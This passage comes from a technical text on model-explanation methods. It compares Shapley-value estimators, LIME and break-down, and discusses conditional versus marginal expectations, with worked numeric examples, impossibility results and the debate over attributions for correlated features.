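Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of axioms. They keep local accuracy and add missingness and consistency. Missingness gives zero attribution to features that are absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's effect on v grows or stays the same for every S, the feature's attribution does not fall.

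All of these properties concern v, which the theorem takes as given. Averaging over the unknown features in a different way produces a different v, whose Shapley values satisfy the properties equally well, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between averages. The dummy property also does not guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets a value of zero. If f(x1, x2) = x1, the model ignores x2, but with the conditional average x2 still gets 0.4 at (2, 1), because knowing x2 gives information about x1. Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for.

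Computing the formula exactly requires v for all 2^M subsets, which is 2,048 for the wine data and over a million for 20 features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the values by sampling. For the contribution of x1, each sample takes these steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random case from the data distribution.
2. Build an input with x*'s values for x1 and every feature ahead of it in the order, and the random case's values for the rest.
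3. Build a second input that is identical except that x1 also comes from the random case.
4. Record f at the first input minus f at the second.

Suppose the random case is (−1, −0.5). If x1 comes first in the order, the sample is f(2, −0.5) − f(−1, −0.5) = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. If x1 comes second, it is f(2, 1) − f(−1, 1) = 3. The estimate is the average of many such differences, and the procedure never has to compute v.

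The number of samples needed per feature depends on how much these differences vary, not on the number of features. In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that about 65,000 samples per feature would bring 99% of contributions within 0.01 of their true values, even at the largest possible variance for a model that outputs probabilities. In their tests, about a thousand samples per feature gave a fairly small error. The total number of samples still grows with the number of features. On a medical dataset with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

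### The average that the standard estimators take

This sampling procedure builds each input from some values of x* and the remaining values of a random case. Averaging the model's responses to these inputs estimates the marginal expectation. In the example, the resulting attributions do not approach 1.8 and −0.6, however many samples the user draws. Štrumbelj and Kononenko define v as a conditional expectation but acknowledge that they consider only distributions with independent features, for which the two expectations are equal. Lundberg and Lee likewise present independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the computation. Their Kernel SHAP algorithm, which obtains Shapley values from a weighted regression over subsets, uses this assumption to estimate v.

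Staniak and Biecek also estimate the marginal expectation instead of the conditional one they define. More data would not bring their estimate closer to their definition, because splicing discards the relevant information from each row. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) write in *midr* that practical SHAP implementations often make the same substitution because the original conditional expectation is hard to estimate.

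Splicing removes only the correlations between the free features and the fixed ones. The free features come from the same row, so they remain correlated with one another as in the data. LIME's default sampler, by contrast, draws every feature separately.

In the two-feature example, holding x1 at 2 and averaging over all values of x2 gives 2 × 0 = 0, and holding x2 at 1 also gives 0. The table shows how much this changes the attributions.

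| | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed, v(∅) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| x1 fixed, v({1}) | 3.2 | 0 |
| x2 fixed, v({2}) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both fixed, f(x*) | 2 | 2 |
| Break-down, x1 first | x1: 2.4, x2: −1.2 | x1: −0.8, x2: 2 |
| Break-down, x2 first | x1: 1.2, x2: 0 | x1: 2, x2: −0.8 |
| Shapley values | x1: 1.8, x2: −0.6 | x1: 0.6, x2: 0.6 |

With the marginal expectation, the two features make the same difference to v, so their Shapley values are equal. Break-down gives −0.8 to whichever feature comes first and 2 to the other, which violates symmetry. The greedy search cannot choose which comes first, because both features move the average by the same amount. A program would have to break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as the order of the columns, and that rule would determine which feature appears to lower the prediction.

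The difference between definition and estimator also affects a claim about additive models, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Staniak and Biecek write that break-down and Shapley values are identical for such models. This is true of their estimator. For f = x1 + x2 at (2, 1), splicing gives x1 a contribution of 2 and x2 a contribution of 1 in either order. Under their definition, the claim fails when features are correlated. If x1 comes first, the conditional contributions are 3.6 for x1 and −0.6 for x2. If x2 comes first, they are 1.2 for x1 and 1.8 for x2. The conditional Shapley values are 2.4 for x1 and 0.6 for x2. Lundberg and Lee are more careful and note that the order matters if the model is non-linear or the features are dependent.

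Lundberg and Lee also describe a shortcut that needs less computation. It also assumes that the model is linear, and it replaces every free feature with its mean. For x1·x2, this changes the baseline from 0.8, the average product, to 0, the product of the two means. The shortcut gives a third set of attributions for the same prediction, in which each feature gets 1 and the total is 2 instead of 1.2.

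### Estimating the conditional distribution

Aas and colleagues observed that Kernel SHAP relies on independence only in estimating v(S), so that estimate can be replaced without changing the rest of the algorithm. They proposed several replacements, which draw the free features from an estimate of their distribution given the fixed ones.

The simplest assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution. Write μ for the vector of means, C for the covariance matrix, and R for the features outside S. Given x*_S, the features in R are then also normal, with

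mean μ_R + C_RS·C_SS⁻¹·(x*_S − μ_S) and covariance C_RR − C_RS·C_SS⁻¹·C_SR.

The subscripts select blocks of the matrix, so C_RS contains the covariances between the free and the fixed features. In the example, x2 has mean 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 in the vertical strip at x1 = 2. In practice, the user estimates μ and C from the training data, draws perhaps a thousand values of the free features, and averages f over them.

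For the many features that are skewed or have several peaks, Aas and colleagues propose a Gaussian copula. It converts each value to its percentile and then to the normal score at that percentile, samples from the conditional normal distribution of the scores, and converts the draws back to the original scale. Suppose a wine's alcohol content is at the 90th percentile, a score of 1.28, and alcohol scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the scores of another measurement. The draws for the other measurement then centre on a score of 0.64, its 74th percentile. Each feature can have any distribution, but the dependence between features must still follow the normal pattern. The copula would therefore miss a relationship in which one feature is high whenever another is either very high or very low.

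The third proposal estimates the conditional expectation without a formula for the distribution. It weights each training row by how closely the row matches x* on the fixed features S, using a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ. It then replaces each row's values for those features with x*'s values and takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. This reintroduces a bandwidth, which the definition does not need, though closeness here depends only on the features in S.

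In the two-feature example, with plenty of data, a kernel with bandwidth σ gives the estimates v({1}) = 3.2/(1 + σ²) and v({2}) = 0.8/(1 + σ²), so the Shapley value of x1 is 0.6 + 1.2/(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.1, the attributions are 1.79 and −0.59, close to the conditional answer. At σ = 1, they are 1.2 and 0. As σ grows without limit, the rows become equally weighted and the attributions approach the marginal answer, 0.6 and 0.6. A narrow kernel is more accurate on average, but it uses few rows, which makes its estimates noisy. Only about one row in 90 has x1 within 0.1 of 2, and the share of nearby rows shrinks quickly as S includes more features. Aas and colleagues tried choosing σ with a statistical criterion that balances these two errors, but this was slow enough that they also tested a fixed value of 0.1. In their experiments with ten features, they used weighted rows when S had at most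 three features and the normal or copula formula for larger sets.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) adds generative methods, which learn the conditional distribution with a more flexible model. One of these, ctree, fits a decision tree for each subset S, with the fixed features as inputs and the free features as the outcome. It finds the leaf that contains x* and draws values of the free features from the training rows in that leaf. The tree splits only on features that pass a significance test for dependence with the free features. If none pass, the tree does not split, and the draws are the same as under the marginal method.

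Another generative method, VAEAC, trains a single neural network for all subsets by masking some of the features in each row and learning to fill them in. Both VAEAC and ctree can handle categories as well as numbers, while the normal, copula and weighted-row methods need the categories recoded first. The main practical difference is that ctree needs a separate model for every subset except the empty and full ones, which comes to 2,046 models for the wine data.

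Regression can estimate v(S) without generating any values. Since v(S) is the best prediction of f's output from the features in S, the user can run f once on every training row and regress the outputs on those features. In the example, the outputs of x1·x2 average 0.8·x1² at each value of x1, so a regression that can fit a curve gives 3.2 at x1 = 2. A linear regression gives a flat line at 0.8, because the outputs are equally high at both ends of x1's range. With linear regressions for both features, the Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.6. These match the marginal values by coincidence, and a user who compared the two methods might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

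The regression approach resembles a 2009 method by Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague, who retrained the classifier on each subset of the features and compared its predictions for x*. Their method fits new models to the original labels, so it partly explains what the learning algorithm would have done with less information. The regression approach uses f's outputs instead, so it still describes the fitted f.

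Fitting one regression per subset again requires 2,046 models for the wine data. Olsen and colleagues also describe a version that fits a single regression for all subsets. It copies every training row once for each subset, replaces the unknown values with zeros, and adds indicators that mark them as missing. A thousand rows with 8 features become 254,000 rows, and with 16 features they become 65.5 million.

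Olsen and colleagues call this single regression a surrogate, so readers may confuse it with LIME's surrogate. Unlike LIME's, this regression estimates v(S) over the whole population, and users do not interpret its coefficients. It can be a random forest or a neural network as opaque as f.

The choice between sampling and regression also affects how much work the user can reuse. A model of the features' distribution does not involve f, so an analyst who compares several black boxes on the same data can fit it once. A regression on f's outputs has to be fitted again for each black box, but it queries f only at real training rows. Olsen and colleagues report that regression methods are often slow to train but then explain new predictions quickly. Sampling methods tend to be faster to train and slower to explain new predictions.

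### What the averages assume about the data

Both expectations compare x* with a whole population, so the attributions can depend on how strongly the features are correlated in it. For x1·x2 at (2, 1), with standard normal features and correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley values are 1 + ρ for x1 and 1 − 2ρ for x2. The marginal values are both 1 − ρ/2. All of these equal 1 at ρ = 0. As ρ rises, the marginal values fall slowly, while the conditional value of x2 reaches zero at ρ = 0.5 and then becomes negative. An analyst with 100 rows from a population with ρ = 0.5 would typically misestimate the correlation by about 0.08, so the sign of x2's estimated conditional attribution would be largely a matter of chance.

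The marginal expectation is easier to estimate from data than the conditional expectation, because any set of rows from the population is enough. But it relies on f giving sensible outputs at off-distribution points such as (2, −1).

The conditional expectation mostly avoids such inputs if the distribution is estimated well. But estimating it requires information about cases that match x* on each subset of features, including subsets that leave only one feature free. For the wine data, this means knowing how alcohol varies among wines that match x* on the other ten measurements, and a dataset may contain no such wine except x* itself. The estimate then depends mainly on the assumed normal distribution, the kernel width or the regression's flexibility. Two analysts who agree on f, x* and the definition of v can therefore report different attributions.

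## Theorems that connect the two methods and show where they differ

A Shapley value is an average over feature orders, but the right regression also gives it exactly. A LIME coefficient comes from a regression and can reduce to a difference between expected responses. One estimator of the conditional expectation needs a bandwidth, as LIME does. These links make it easier to see which differences between the methods are real.

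### Shapley values from a weighted regression

Lundberg and Lee start from LIME's objective with a surrogate whose M inputs are zeros and ones. A 1 means that a feature belongs to the set S and keeps its value in x*, and a 0 means that it is free. The surrogate predicts φ_0 plus the φ_j of every feature in S, and the regression fits these predictions to v(S). Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are the Shapley values of v if the regression has no penalty and weights each set by the Shapley kernel,

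k(S) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ].

The denominator is zero for the empty set and the full set, so both have infinite weight. This forces the surrogate to equal the average prediction when no feature is fixed and f(x*) when all are, a property called local accuracy. Software can impose these two equations as constraints or, as Aas and colleagues suggest, replace the infinite weights with a large number such as a million.

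In the two-feature example, the regression gives the Shapley values calculated earlier for both kinds of expectation. The constraints are φ_0 = 0.8 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 1.2. With the marginal expectation, fixing either feature alone changes the average by −0.8, so the regression minimises (−0.8 − φ_1)² + (−0.8 − φ_2)², which gives φ_1 = φ_2 = 0.6. With the conditional expectation, the changes are 2.4 and 0, which gives φ_1 = 1.8 and φ_2 = −0.6.

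The Shapley kernel's shape first matters with four features, because with two or three it weights all the partial sets equally. Suppose a model has four yes/no inputs and outputs 1 if the first three are all "yes" and 0 otherwise. All four inputs are "yes" in the observation, and a missing feature counts as "no". The Shapley kernel gives a weight of ¼ to each set of one or three features and ⅛ to each set of two. The table compares it with equal weights and with LIME's default kernel, applied to all 16 combinations of inputs.

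| Weights | Each of the first three features | Fourth feature | Surrogate's prediction at x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal weights, with the two constraints | 0.313 | 0.063 | 1 |
| LIME's default kernel, no constraints | 0.293 | 0 | 0.56 |

With equal weights, the fourth feature gets some credit even though the model ignores it. With LIME's kernel it gets none, but the surrogate's prediction is little more than half of the true output.

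The Shapley kernel weights a set by its size, not by how close its inputs are to x*. For the wine data, a set that fixes one or ten measurements has a weight of 1/11, while a set that fixes five has a weight of 1/1,386. When only one measurement is fixed, the inputs mostly resemble other wines, which means that much of the regression's weight lies far from x*. Kernel SHAP therefore has the form of a LIME surrogate but is not local in the same sense.

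In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee compared LIME with Shapley values on decision trees. For a tree that used all ten features, some of LIME's estimated effects had the opposite sign to the Shapley values. They attribute this to LIME's kernel, but they ran LIME's public code, which may have differed in other ways too. With the same number of queries, the regression also estimated Shapley values much more accurately than sampling feature orders did.

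Like the uniqueness theorem, this result takes v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the different versions of v give such different results that the usual uniqueness claim becomes meaningless. They propose replacing missing features with fixed baseline values, which someone still has to choose, and prove a separate uniqueness result for that version.

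### A LIME coefficient as an expected response

As the bandwidth grows without limit, default LIME weights all its points equally. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, with p bins per feature, the coefficient of feature j then becomes

β_j = p/(p − 1) · ( E[f | feature j in x*'s bin] − E[f] ).

Both averages use LIME's own samples. The difference in brackets resembles the first step of break-down when feature j comes first. However, LIME fixes only the feature's bin, not its exact value, and draws the other features independently. The factor p/(p − 1), or 4/3 with four bins, appears because LIME compares points inside the bin with points outside it, whereas E[f] averages over both.

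For additive models, using many narrow bins brings LIME's coefficients close to the marginal Shapley values. For example, if f = x1 + x2 and x* = (2, 1), default LIME gives both features a coefficient of about 1.84, because 2 and 1 fall in the same bin. With many narrow bins, the coefficients approach 2 and 1, which are the marginal Shapley values. Garreau and von Luxburg show that each coefficient depends only on that feature's own part of an additive function. The bandwidth has no effect here because the model is linear. Narrow bins make the estimates noisier, however, because fewer samples land in the same bin as x*.

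The two methods no longer agree when features interact. For x1·x2, LIME's large-bandwidth limit is zero for both features, because the other feature averages to zero whatever bin the first one is in. At the default bandwidth the coefficients are about 0.23. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for products, the kernel raises the average of the other feature from 0 to about 0.12, and multiplying that by 1.84 gives 0.23. Marginal Shapley values are 0.6 because they also include the step in which the other feature is already fixed, which has no counterpart in LIME's limit.

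The default bandwidth is closer to this limit when there are more features. With two features, the kernel increases the share of weight in x*'s bin on any one feature from 25% to 32%. With the 11 wine measurements, it increases the share only to 26%. Unless the model has interactions among many features, default LIME on such a table probably reflects single-feature expected responses more than slopes near x*.

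### A bandwidth inside the conditional expectation

Aas and colleagues estimate the conditional expectation v(S) with a kernel-weighted average over training rows. They point out that, when it uses all the training rows, this is a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard local average that gives nearby observations the most weight. Fitting a constant surrogate by weighted least squares gives the same estimate, because the constant a that minimises Σ w_i·(y_i − a)² is the weighted average of the y_i. Here the y_i are the model's outputs for the spliced training rows, and the w_i are the rows' kernel weights.

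LIME fits one linear model, while this estimator fits a separate constant for every set S. The constant can be badly biased where data are sparse. In the two-feature example with S = {1} and σ = 1, the weighted rows centre on x1 = 1 instead of 2, because most of the population lies below 2. The estimate of v({1}) is therefore 1.6, half the correct 3.2. Fitting a local line instead of a constant would give 3.2 at any bandwidth, because the expected output is linear in x1.

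Aas and colleagues took their criterion for choosing the bandwidth σ from the link to regression. In principle, the user has to apply the criterion separately for every set and every explained observation, so they also tried one bandwidth for all sets of the same size.

The conditional expectation is defined without the bandwidth σ, so with more data the user can shrink σ and approach one correct value. In LIME, the bandwidth is part of the definition of the explanation, so even a user with unlimited queries would have to choose it, and different choices would lead to different answers.

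### What still separates the answers

The table compares the results for x1·x2 at (2, 1). The surrogates with slopes use a kernel with σ = 1. A surrogate's starting average is the weighted average of f over its sampled points.

| Method | What the numbers measure | x1 | x2 | Starting average | Prediction reached at x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default LIME | Effect of being in x*'s bin | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
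| LIME, infinite bandwidth | Effect of being in x*'s bin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear surrogate, points centred on x* | Slope | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Linear surrogate, correlated data | Slope | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 2.12 |
| Shapley values, marginal | Contribution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Shapley values, conditional | Contribution | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |

Slopes measure how the prediction responds to a small change in each feature, while contributions divide the gap between the prediction and the starting average among the features. For a linear model with independent features, multiplying each slope by the difference between x*'s value and the feature's average gives the Shapley value. No such conversion exists in general for a curved model. The surrogate centred on x* has a starting average of 2, which equals the prediction at x*, so there is no gap to divide, but its slopes of 1 and 2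 are still what someone planning a small change needs.

Aas and colleagues illustrate another difference with a driver's predicted risk of crashing. Shapley values divide the gap between that risk and the average over everyone with a licence, whereas LIME's values, they write, divide the gap between it and the average over similar drivers. This description of LIME needs two corrections. A least-squares surrogate accounts for the gap only up to its own prediction at x*, which may not equal f(x*). Its coefficients also add up to that gap only after each is multiplied by the distance between x* and the centre of the weighted points. With the correlated data, these products are 0.84 for x1 and 0.12 for x2, which raise the surrogate's prediction from 1.16 at the centre to 2.12 at x*. In default LIME, the "similar drivers" also include nearly everyone. Shapley values can be compared with a local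 average too, if an analyst computes them against a local reference group.

LIME gives up local accuracy partly to keep explanations short. If the user of the four-input model asks for only two features, LIME drops one of the three equally important inputs, and the surrogate's prediction at x* falls from 0.56 to 0.43. Shapley values keep the total correct by giving every feature a number, so an explanation of a model with 100 features may contain 100 numbers. Showing only the largest ones gives an incomplete account of the prediction.

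The remaining difference is the distribution each method averages over. The product of the features averages 0 in LIME's independent draws but 0.8 in the population, so LIME and the marginal Shapley values start from different baselines even when both ignore the link between fixed and free features. This would not matter for an additive model, because its average depends only on how each feature varies separately.

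### Two accounts that cover both families

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to study, and how to summarise the effects of removal. Kernel SHAP and LIME for tabular data both study the prediction. Kernel SHAP removes features by averaging over their marginal distribution and summarises the effects with Shapley values, while LIME draws replacement values from its own distribution and summarises with an additive model. An analyst can change one choice and keep the others, and Covert and colleagues tested more than 60 new combinations. Break-down would fit the same scheme as a summary based on a single ordering of the features.

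The scheme fits LIME's zeros and ones less exactly than it fits Shapley values. In default LIME, a 0 means that the feature lies in some other bin, so a "removed" feature can never take a value near its original one, whereas in Kernel SHAP it can by chance. The factor of 4/3 in the large-bandwidth limit reflects this difference. The scheme does not cover surrogates that fit slopes to small changes in the original features, because they do not remove anything.

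*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) includes slopes by treating eight methods as linear approximations of f. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of x* over which they approximate f and in how they measure error. LIME and Kernel SHAP both multiply x* by random zeros and ones and use squared error. In this account, they differ only in the kernel that weights each pattern of zeros and ones.

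Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If a surrogate fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best surrogate for the whole input space. For x1·x2, the surrogate with slopes 1 and 2 has an error of (x1 − 2)(x2 − 1), which is tiny near (2, 1) but equals 8 at (−2, −1). The theorem does not imply any such error when f is itself linear.

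For that case, Han and colleagues propose testing whether a method recovers the linear model's coefficients. With continuous features, gradients and surrogates based on small Gaussian changes pass. LIME with zeros and ones and Kernel SHAP fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. For a coefficient of 3 and a value of 2, they return 6. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods with small continuous changes for continuous data, and LIME or Kernel SHAP for binary data. But 6 is the correct contribution of that feature relative to a reference of zero, so the test is a reason to reject these methods only if the user wants slopes.

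Their experiments support this reading. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and similar methods did best at identifying features that hardly affected the output. When they added Gaussian noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best in the test that used its own kind of change, so neither result shows that one group is better for all purposes.

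### Shapley values and local behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a positive Shapley value can be completely unreliable as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, although people often read it that way. The result applies to attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is local accuracy with the average prediction as the baseline. Linearity means that, for an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term in the function and its marginal distribution.

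They also assume that some of the reference population lies outside the neighbourhood of x* that interests the user. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

The proof is easy to follow with one feature, because completeness then makes the attribution equal to f(x*) minus the average of f. If x* is 0 and the population is uniform between −1 and 1, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both get an attribution of 0, although one rises and the other falls. If instead f(x) = x only up to x = 0.2 and f then falls with a slope of −5.25, the average drops to −1 and the attribution rises to 1, although f(x) = x still holds near x*. Changing the function away from x* can therefore give any local behaviour any attribution.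 Linearity extends the argument to many features.

So no rule based only on the attribution can reliably tell rising models from falling ones. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a rule by its worst-case chance of being right on each kind of model. The two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same holds for deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all. They cite a clinical trials study that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome, a conclusion that the values alone do not justify.

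The proof covers marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Break-down with the marginal expectation has both properties, so the theorem also applies to it. Conditional Shapley values lack linearity. For x1 + x2 at (2, 1), they give x1 a value of 2.4, although the x1 term contributes only 2. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but leave the proof to future work.

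The inference also fails for much simpler classes of models. For the family of curves f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and the feature's average assumed to be zero, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions predicted how the output changed when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. In almost all the experiments, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients predicted these changes about as well as random guessing.

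Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The comparison used a version of LIME with small Gaussian changes, no bins and no intercept. The results support using local slopes to judge local behaviour, but they are little evidence about default LIME, whose samples cover most of the data's range. Default LIME lacks local accuracy, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it is not necessarily reliable. For x1·(x2 − 0.5) at (2, 1), it gave x1 the wrong sign.

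Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For example, comparing f(2, 1) = 2 with f(2, 1.1) = 2.2 shows that f = x1·x2 rises with x2 at (2, 1). By their formula, about five queries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%, provided that the output never changes faster than the feature. For ten features together, about 20,000 queries are needed. The theorem does not rule out using Shapley values for the different task of dividing the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.

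Later discussions have extended or misdescribed the result more than they have challenged it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains an impossibility theorem for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups of features as a remedy. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but they do advise querying the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a developer must also vouch that the decision function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable before anyone can learn from the explanation. Sarpong and Commey wrongly summarise the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Shapley values satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem concerns what users can infer from them.

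## Arguments over how to treat correlated features

The model f(x1, x2) = x1 does not use its second feature. Suppose again that both features have standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8, and that x* is (2, 1). The average prediction is 0 and f(x*) is 2. Marginal Shapley values give the whole 2 to x1 and nothing to x2. Conditional Shapley values give 1.6 to x1 and 0.4 to x2, so a feature the model never uses gets a fifth of the credit. A linear surrogate fitted to the original features has slopes of 1 and 0 whatever the sampling distribution, unless all the points lie on one line.

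The conditional Shapley value of x2 is 0.4 because it averages x2's contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known. If x2 is known first, learning that it is 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.8, which raises the expected output by 0.8. If x1 is already known, x2 adds nothing. Two regressions on the correlated data give the same two numbers. Regressing the model's outputs on x2 alone gives a slope of 0.8, while regressing them on both features gives x2 a slope of 0. The surrogate uses only the second regression, whereas the conditional Shapley value in effect averages the two slopes.

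### Information about the output, or influence on it

Aas and colleagues favour the conditional expectation and warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. By their standard, the marginal answer for f = x1 overstates x1 by 0.4. But that standard assumes the conditional values are correct, which their opponents deny. A better argument for conditioning is that x2 carries information about the prediction that the user sometimes needs. Suppose x2 records an applicant's ethnicity and x1 is a score based on their neighbourhood. A lender whose model uses only x1 may still be discriminating through a proxy. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give redlining as the classic case and note that conditional values can reflect this indirect influence, while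 marginal values never do.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal expectation by distinguishing a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The true features may be correlated, but only the entered numbers cause the program's output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the others. An input's contribution therefore depends on what happens when someone sets it. In the notation of causal inference, this is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x*_S)], where "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. Setting the inputs in S leaves the joint distribution of the other inputs unchanged, so the result is the marginal expectation.

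On this view, Kernel SHAP's independence assumption gives the right answer by accident, and estimating the conditional expectation more accurately makes the explanation worse. Janzing and colleagues cite the work of Aas and colleagues as an example of this mistaken attempt at improvement.

The problem appears with two binary features that are always equal, each being 1 half the time. At (1, 1), the models f = x1 and f = x2 both have conditional Shapley values of ¼ for each feature. An auditor therefore could not tell from these values which feature a model uses, however much data were available.

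The proxy argument still holds despite this objection, because someone worried about discrimination may not care which column the program uses. But Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find a proxy. Reporting the marginal values of 2 and 0 alongside the correlation of 0.8 lets readers see separately which column the program uses and how strongly the columns are correlated, while the conditional values of 1.6 and 0.4 combine the two facts.

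Changing a program's input also differs from intervening in the world. A model can predict more drownings when someone enters higher ice cream sales, although ice cream sales do not cause drownings. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) work out when a change in the prediction can be read causally. They change one binary feature from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over a dataset. This average is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold: the dataset includes every relevant variable, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, and the data show no independences beyond those that the causal structure implies. If a direct cause is missing from the data and no recorded feature stands in for it,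 they rule out a causal reading. These conditions are demanding, and they also apply to marginal Shapley values.

### Which axioms fail

Sundararajan and Najmi apply the Shapley axioms to the model f instead of to the value function v(S). Their dummy axiom therefore requires an attribution of zero for any feature that f does not use, such as x2 in the opening example. The conditional value of 0.4 for x2 violates this axiom.

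Conditional Shapley values can give a higher feature value a lower attribution even when f rises with that feature. Take f = 100·x + y and a population in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. The conditional Shapley value of y is about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). Because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, learning that y is 0 implies that x is 1, which raises the expected prediction. A user who read these numbers as effects of y would wrongly conclude that raising y lowers the prediction.

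Their claim that conditional values violate linearity is weaker. In their example, a rare case has x = 5 and y = 5, while everywhere else x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. They first explain the function y² using only the feature y, which gets 22.5. They then explain the function x using only the feature x, so y gets nothing. Linearity requires y to get 22.5 for x + y², but it gets 13.25. If both features are included in all three calculations, however, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. Linearity fails only because the list of features changes between the calculations.

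The choice of which features to explain affects conditional Shapley values, as Kumar and colleagues show by adding a redundant feature. In the opening example, suppose the dataset also contains an exact copy of x2. The model still uses only x1, but the conditional Shapley value of x1 falls from 1.6 to 1.47. x2 and its copy get 0.27 each, or 0.53 together, compared with 0.4 for x2 before the copy was added. The marginal values remain 2, 0 and 0. Chen and colleagues observed the same effect with a linear model of five-year mortality fitted to a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model did not use body-mass index, but adding it to the list of features to be explained gave it conditional credit and reduced the credit of the features the model did use.

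Sundararajan and Najmi raise a further problem with conditioning on exact matches in the data. If no other row shares any of x*'s values, fixing any single feature leaves only x* itself. All features then get equal attributions, so for f = x1 at (2, 1) each gets 1. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had coefficients of zero but still got nonzero attributions, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. The objection applies to this crude estimator; smoother estimators avoid the problem but require a bandwidth or a distributional assumption that affects the answer.

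Marginal Shapley values do better on these tests. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer attributions computed against a fixed baseline, and marginal Shapley values average these attributions over baselines drawn from the data. Averaging preserves the dummy property and linearity, and a feature's attribution still rises with the feature when f does.

Attributions computed by averaging over the data can give unequal credit to two features that have the same value and that the function treats alike. For f = x1 + x2 with independent features, let x1 be 2 in 10% of cases and x2 be 2 in 50%, both being 1 otherwise. Their averages are 1.1 and 1.5, so at (2, 2) x1 gets 0.9 and x2 gets 0.5. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is the right result, because x1 is further from its average and so accounts for more of the gap between this prediction and the average one. That seems correct, since a feature at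 its average would otherwise get credit for a deviation it did not contribute to.

Sundararajan and Najmi also dispute Lundberg and Lee's claim that local accuracy, missingness and consistency uniquely determine Shapley values. The break-down method with one fixed feature order satisfies all three. For the model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with features that are almost always 0, break-down gives nearly all of the attribution to the last feature in the order, while Shapley values give each feature a third. The uniqueness result therefore needs symmetry as a separate axiom.

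### Inputs the model has never seen

The strongest objection to the marginal expectation is that it depends on the model's outputs at off-distribution points. Suppose a second model equals x1 but adds 10 whenever x1 and x2 differ by more than 3. This happens about twice in a million cases in the population, so the two models would look the same on any ordinary test set. But the marginal average with x1 fixed at 2 includes many values of x2 below −1, and the second model adds 10 for each of them. The marginal Shapley values change from 2 and 0 to about 2.68 and −0.68, while the conditional values stay at 1.6 and 0.4.

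In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a data analyst adds a third feature equal to the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third from its marginal distribution almost always produces an input that breaks this rule, unlike any input in the training data. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, later published as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, on importance measures that shuffle features. Shuffling forces the model to extrapolate, and the importance scores depend heavily on how it does so. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) also warn about infeasible inputs in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The "data manifold" is the region of input space where real cases occur.

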